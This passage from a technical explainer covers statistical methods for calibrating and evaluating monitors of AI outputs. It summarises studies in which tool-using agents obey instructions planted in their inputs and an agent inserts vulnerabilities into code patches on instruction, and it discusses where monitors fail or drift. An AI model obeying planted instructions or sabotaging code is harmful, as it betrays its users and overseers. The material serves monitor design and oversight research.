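### Nested cross-validation

*Cross-validation* divides the data into parts, called folds, and tests on each fold in turn. It doesn't remove the bias by itself. If a team tests 20 prompts, averages each prompt's score over five folds, and reports the highest average, it is still reporting the best of 20 noisy results.

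Nested cross-validation keeps each test fold out of every step of choosing parameters. The team with 200 outputs could use it to compare 20 prompts, each of which needs its own threshold.

1. Divide the outputs into five outer folds of 40, each with 8 bad and 32 good outputs.
2. Set one outer fold aside, and divide the other 160 outputs into four inner folds of 40.
3. For each prompt, choose the threshold on three inner folds and score it on the fourth. Do this four times, so that each inner fold serves as the test once, and average the scores.
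4. Take the prompt with the best average, and choose its threshold again using all 160 outputs.
5. Apply that prompt and threshold to the 40 outputs set aside, and record the verdicts.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each of the other outer folds.

The team now has 200 verdicts, each made with settings chosen without that output, and can calculate the detection rate from all 40 bad outputs. It then repeats the selection on all 200 outputs to get settings for actual use. The verifier has to score each output only once per prompt, or 4,000 times in total, because every selection reuses the same scores.

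The inner folds make the comparison between prompts fair. Without them, a team would choose each prompt's threshold on the same data it uses to compare the prompts, which would favour prompts with noisier scores because they gain more from a lucky threshold. A team that tunes only the threshold of a single prompt can skip step 3.

Suppose a team has 200 outputs, half of them bad, and a monitor whose scores are unrelated to which ones are bad. If the team picks the threshold with the highest accuracy and reports its accuracy on the same outputs, it will get about 54% on average. Nested cross-validation, which measures accuracy on outputs that weren't used to choose the threshold, gives the correct figure of 50% on average.

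The result describes the selection procedure rather than a single prompt, since the selected prompt may differ across the five rounds. It usually underestimates performance slightly, because the selection in each round uses 160 labels and the final selection uses all 200.

Nested cross-validation covers only the steps that a computer can rerun. If someone reads the verifier's mistakes on all 200 outputs and rewrites the prompt, every outer fold has influenced the prompt, and the bias returns. It also returns if the team tries several selection procedures and reports the one with the best nested result.

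### Keeping related outputs together

Li and colleagues split their data by source question so that overlapping items couldn't leak information, and the same precaution applies to every split described above. Suppose the 200 outputs come from 40 conversations, with five outputs from each. If the team splits the outputs in half at random, about 94% of the conversations will have outputs in both halves. The team should instead assign whole conversations to folds, and likewise keep together several answers to one problem or near copies of one document.

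*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) measured how much this matters for monitors of AI agents that use tools such as email. An attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads, and the monitor tries to predict whether the agent will obey them. The main dataset pairs each of 40 user tasks with each of six planted instructions, giving 240 cases. Ordinary cross-validation folds therefore put the same user task in both the training and test data.

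| Monitor | AUROC, ordinary folds | AUROC, each task kept in one fold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the agent's internal activity | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Logistic regression on weighted word counts | 0.855 | 0.780 |
| Naive Bayes, a simpler method, on word counts | 0.793 | 0.673 |

The simplest monitor's performance dropped the most, presumably because it had partly learned to recognise tasks on which the agent tends to obey. The 95% confidence interval for the first monitor also widened, from 0.799 to 0.897 when Sinha resampled individual cases to 0.767 to 0.920 when he resampled whole tasks. A team that tunes only a threshold would probably see a smaller drop, because a threshold can't memorise a task, but its confidence interval would still be too narrow if it resampled individual cases.

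### Conformal risk control

A calibration set doesn't ensure that a verifier will stay within a false alarm limit. *Conformal risk control* sets the threshold slightly more cautiously, so that the true false alarm rate stays within the limit on average. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use it for monitors that check a language model's output while the model is still writing it. With *n* good outputs for calibration and a limit *ε*, the rule picks the lowest threshold for which

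(false alarms + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *ε*.

Adding 1 means counting the next good output as a false alarm in advance. With 100 good outputs and a 5% limit, the rule allows four false alarms, because 5/101 is just under 5% and 6/101 is over it. The threshold is the fifth-highest score, and the verifier flags only outputs that score higher. If no scores tie, the next good output raises a false alarm only if its score ranks in the top five of all 101, which has a probability of 5/101.

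This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter rule, which caps the chance that the team's own threshold breaks the limit. The order-statistic rule from the proof-checking study gives the same kind of guarantee. The table compares the rules for a 5% limit and 100 good outputs with no tied scores.

| Rule | False alarms allowed | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
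|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate at most 5% | 5 | 5.9% | 62% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 5.0% | 44% |
| Order-statistic rule with a 10% risk | 1 | 2.0% | 4% |

Conformal risk control suits an organisation that recalibrates often or runs many monitors, because such an organisation cares about the average. With this method, a team that sets one threshold and uses it for a year has a 44% chance of exceeding its limit for the whole year. That team would probably prefer the stricter rule, even though it lowers the detection rate.

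Schirmer and colleagues tested both rules on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. A second model scored each step, and the monitor raised an alarm at the first step whose score fell below the threshold. Each solution therefore counts as a single item, judged by its lowest-scoring step. Both rules kept false alarms within the limits. Two monitors that fit a separate statistical model for each step sometimes caught more wrong solutions than the single-threshold monitor, but later. The single-threshold monitor raised its alarms about halfway through a solution.

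The guarantee covers only false alarms, so detection still depends on the quality of the scores. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the second model's scores with the writing model's own word probabilities, detection at a false alarm limit of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%. Conformal risk control also requires that the calibration outputs be the same kind as those in use, and that lowering the threshold never reduce the number of false alarms. The second condition holds for thresholds, but prompts cannot be ordered this way.

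### Learn-then-Test

*Learn-then-Test* works for any list of settings. It treats every setting as unacceptable until the data show otherwise. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) explain it in their monograph, *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, which describes the usual search for the best measured result as a best-effort method with no guarantee.

Suppose a team has 20 prompts, each with a fixed threshold, and wants a false alarm rate of at most 10%. It tests them on 200 good outputs. For each prompt, it asks how likely so few false alarms would be if the true rate were exactly 10%. This probability is the *p*-value:

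*p* = Σ C(200, *j*) 0.1ʲ 0.9²⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = 0 to the observed number of false alarms.

The team accepts a 10% risk of approving at least one bad prompt. It divides that risk by 20 (the Bonferroni correction) and approves only prompts with *p* ≤ 0.005. Each bad prompt then has at most a 0.5% chance of approval, so the chance of approving at least one is at most 20 × 0.5% = 10%, even if the prompts' errors are correlated.

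| Settings tested | Largest *p*-value approved | False alarms allowed among 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 14 (7%) |
| 20 | 0.005 | 9 (4.5%) |
| 4,480 | 0.00002 | 4 (2%) |

There is at least a 90% probability that every approved prompt has a false alarm rate of at most 10%. The team can therefore choose among them for any reason, including their detection rates on the same data. But to estimate the chosen prompt's detection rate fairly, the team still needs bad outputs that weren't used to choose it.

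Thresholds for a single verifier don't need the correction. The team can test them in order, from the strictest to the loosest, each at the full 10% risk, and stop at the first failure. It approves an unacceptable threshold only if it approves the first unacceptable one on the list, and the chance of that is at most 10%. In this example, the team can allow 14 false alarms rather than nine.

The main weakness of Learn-then-Test is that it rejects many good settings. A prompt with a true false alarm rate of 6%, well within the limit, would have the nine or fewer false alarms needed for approval only 23% of the time, so the team might approve nothing. The team must also list the prompts before seeing the calibration results. Farzaneh and Simeone suggest drawing up the list with an ordinary search, which is fine if the search doesn't use the calibration data.

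### Adjusting a setting during use

A team that learns how its decisions turned out can keep adjusting a setting after deployment. Overman and Bayati (2026) test this in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. For each of 300 software problems, an AI agent wrote three patches. The one it had put the most work into had a 50% chance of containing a vulnerability that the researchers had told the agent to insert. Ten runs of a weaker model rated every patch, and the system chose the patch with the highest value of

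usefulness − *λ* × (total difference between its ratings and those of the simplest patch).

The simplest patch was always safe, so a higher *λ* makes the system more cautious. After each choice, *λ* changes by *η*(*ℓ* − *α*), where *ℓ* is 1 if the chosen patch was vulnerable and 0 if it was safe, *α* is the target share of vulnerable patches, and *η* is the step size. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.3, one vulnerable patch raises *λ* by 0.285 and each safe one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 safe patches to cancel one vulnerable patch, which matches the target of one in 20.

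Adding up the changes over *T* choices gives

share of vulnerable patches − *α* = (final *λ* − initial *λ*) / (*ηT*).

Once *λ* is high enough, the system always picks the safe patch, so *λ* can't grow without limit. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero or stays below it as *T* increases. The argument doesn't assume that later problems resemble earlier ones. (In this experiment *λ* also can't fall below zero, which turns the equation into an upper limit.)

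| Target | Vulnerable patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the simplest patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets but made the agent much less useful. In text-based games, the violation rate was 6.2% against a target of 5%, probably because 100 steps were too few for the early errors to average out.

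The method requires labels showing whether each choice was harmful. Overman and Bayati had them because they had planned the vulnerabilities, but they acknowledge that in practice labels may arrive rarely or come from an unreliable judge. They also advise against relying on the method for very rare catastrophes. A system that causes a disaster once in 10,000 actions easily meets a 5% target.

### How an evaluation set wears out

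An evaluation set gives an unbiased result the first time a team uses it. If the team changes the prompt in response and tests again, it is now using the set for calibration.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, and divided them equally into a training set and a *holdout*, a set kept back for testing. A simulated analyst picked the 500 numbers that correlated best with the label in the training set, dropped those whose correlation didn't also appear in the holdout, and combined the rest into a classifier. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout. Each check against the holdout revealed a little about it, and the checks together revealed enough for the classifier to fit the holdout's noise.

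In the overview *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues compare how much holdout data different approaches need. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. If the analyst sees exact answers and can use them to choose later questions, the amount can grow in proportion to the number of questions. Adding random noise to every answer reduces this to roughly the square root of the number of questions, so 100 times as many questions need about 10 times as much data.

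The *reusable holdout* answers most questions without revealing the holdout result. The analyst may study the training set freely but can reach the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout. For each question, the program compares the training and holdout results. If they differ by less than a slightly random tolerance, it returns the training result. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with noise added.

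With a tolerance of about 4 points, Thresholdout would report 86% for a prompt that scores 86% on the training set and 84% on the holdout. For a prompt that scores 91% and 83%, it would report 83% with a little noise added. The team learns that the second prompt has overfitted the training set, but the noise hides the contribution of any single holdout example. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting the holdout, although the reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points.

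Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the training and holdout sets disagree stays within a limit that grows with the square of that size. But it needs a large holdout set. One theorem behind the approach caps the chance that a result differs from the truth by more than *ε* at 6 exp(−*ε*²*n*), where *n* is the number of holdout examples. At 95% confidence, 100 examples give a margin of 22 points, and a margin of 5 points requires about 1,900. A team with 100 expert labels would do better to let one person hold the evaluation set, run very few tests on it, and report how many.

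### Showing the whole curve, and AUROC

A team can also publish the whole ROC curve instead of choosing a threshold, so that readers can pick the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections that suits their own use. Readers who pick the best-looking point and expect the same performance on new outputs will again be too optimistic.

The ends of the curve are the least reliable. An online post, *PSA: Consider alternatives to AUROC when reporting classifier metrics for alignment*, recommends reporting detection rates at false alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, which makes sense for a monitor that checks millions of outputs. But with 1,000 good outputs in the test set, an observed rate of 0.1% is a single false alarm, and the true rate at that threshold averages 2/1,001, about twice as high.

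AUROC summarises the whole ROC curve in one number, so two monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of bad outputs at a given false alarm rate. Suppose one monitor scores half of the bad outputs above every good output and scores the rest no differently from good outputs. A second monitor's scores for good and bad outputs follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Both can have an AUROC of 0.75, but at a false alarm rate of 1%, the first catches about 51% of bad outputs and the second about 9%.

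Another objection, from Dang and colleagues, is that a high AUROC shows that a good threshold exists, not that anyone can find it. In Sinha's study, a monitor that combined several scores had an AUROC of 0.999 on 200 reconstructed agent records, 160 with an attack and 40 without. Its accuracy was 20% at the default threshold of 0.5, the same as if it had flagged nothing, and 98% at a threshold of 0.453. Two of the simpler monitors in the study seem to have given every record a score of zero, which probably lowered the combined score below 0.5.

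Sinha chose the threshold of 0.453 using the same 200 records, so the 98% is slightly suspect, but a difference of 78 points is too large to be luck. A small calibration set would probably have revealed the problem. Another monitor in the same test, which compares the agent's internal activity with typical examples of each class, was 99.5% accurate with a preset threshold of 0.5, a natural choice for that kind of score.

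Reporting performance at a chosen threshold instead of AUROC can reintroduce post-hoc tuning. In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) show that one method can have a higher AUROC than another (0.88 against 0.86) but make more errors on the inputs it accepts (15.7% against 14.3%). They propose reporting those errors at required detection and false alarm rates, but they choose the threshold and calculate the errors on the same examples.

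AUROC is still the right figure for comparing how well verifiers separate good outputs from bad ones before anyone has set a threshold, especially if each user will calibrate the verifier on local data. It also suits a team that reviews a fixed number of outputs each day, starting with the most suspicious. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends it for this case when the threshold is uncertain. A team that must decide whether to flag each output as it arrives should also report results at a threshold it chose on other data.

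### What held-out data can't fix

All methods of choosing settings before use assume that later outputs will resemble the labelled ones. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a team sets a threshold that gives a 5% false alarm rate. If every score later rises by half a standard deviation, the AUROC stays the same but the false alarm rate rises to 12.6%. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2024) warns that reporting only the AUROC on a test set hides this kind of shift.

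Sinha saw thresholds drift in a test on synthetic cases, even though the monitor still ranked every case correctly. His results on real agent tasks show signs of the same problem. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.756 on new types of attack and 0.837 on travel tasks, but only 0.724 on the two sets combined. Its scores were on different scales in the two sets, so a threshold that suited one would have suited the other less well.

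Online adjustment can handle some shift if labels keep arriving. When Overman and Bayati raised the share of problems with a sabotaged patch from 20% to 80% partway through a run, their system stayed within about two points of its target. A simpler system, which adjusted how many of the reviewing models had to approve a patch, went far above the target.

Splitting the data differently can't supply examples of a behaviour that the data lack. A team with only good outputs can still control false alarms, but it can't measure how often it would catch bad ones. In Sinha's study, the agent obeyed none of the 249 planted instructions in banking and workplace chat tasks, so how well the monitors would detect obedience there is unknown.

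An evaluation set can also lack the right comparison cases. Sinha trained some monitors to separate cases where the agent obeyed an attack from all other cases, most of which also contained an attack. Before the agent acted, one monitor flagged all 141 cases where the agent went on to obey, but also all 99 where it resisted. The monitor had mostly learned to detect attacks, so it would have looked excellent on an evaluation set containing only obeyed attacks and ordinary tasks.

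Scarce labels limit every method. To estimate a detection rate of 80% to within five points with 95% confidence, a team needs about 246 bad outputs for evaluation alone. If one output in 100 is bad, the team must label about 24,600 randomly chosen outputs to find that many. Selecting suspicious outputs to label requires fewer labels, but it tends to miss bad outputs that look normal. Farzaneh and Simeone also cover methods that add many AI-generated labels to a small number of human ones. These methods still need the human labels to estimate and correct errors in the AI labels.
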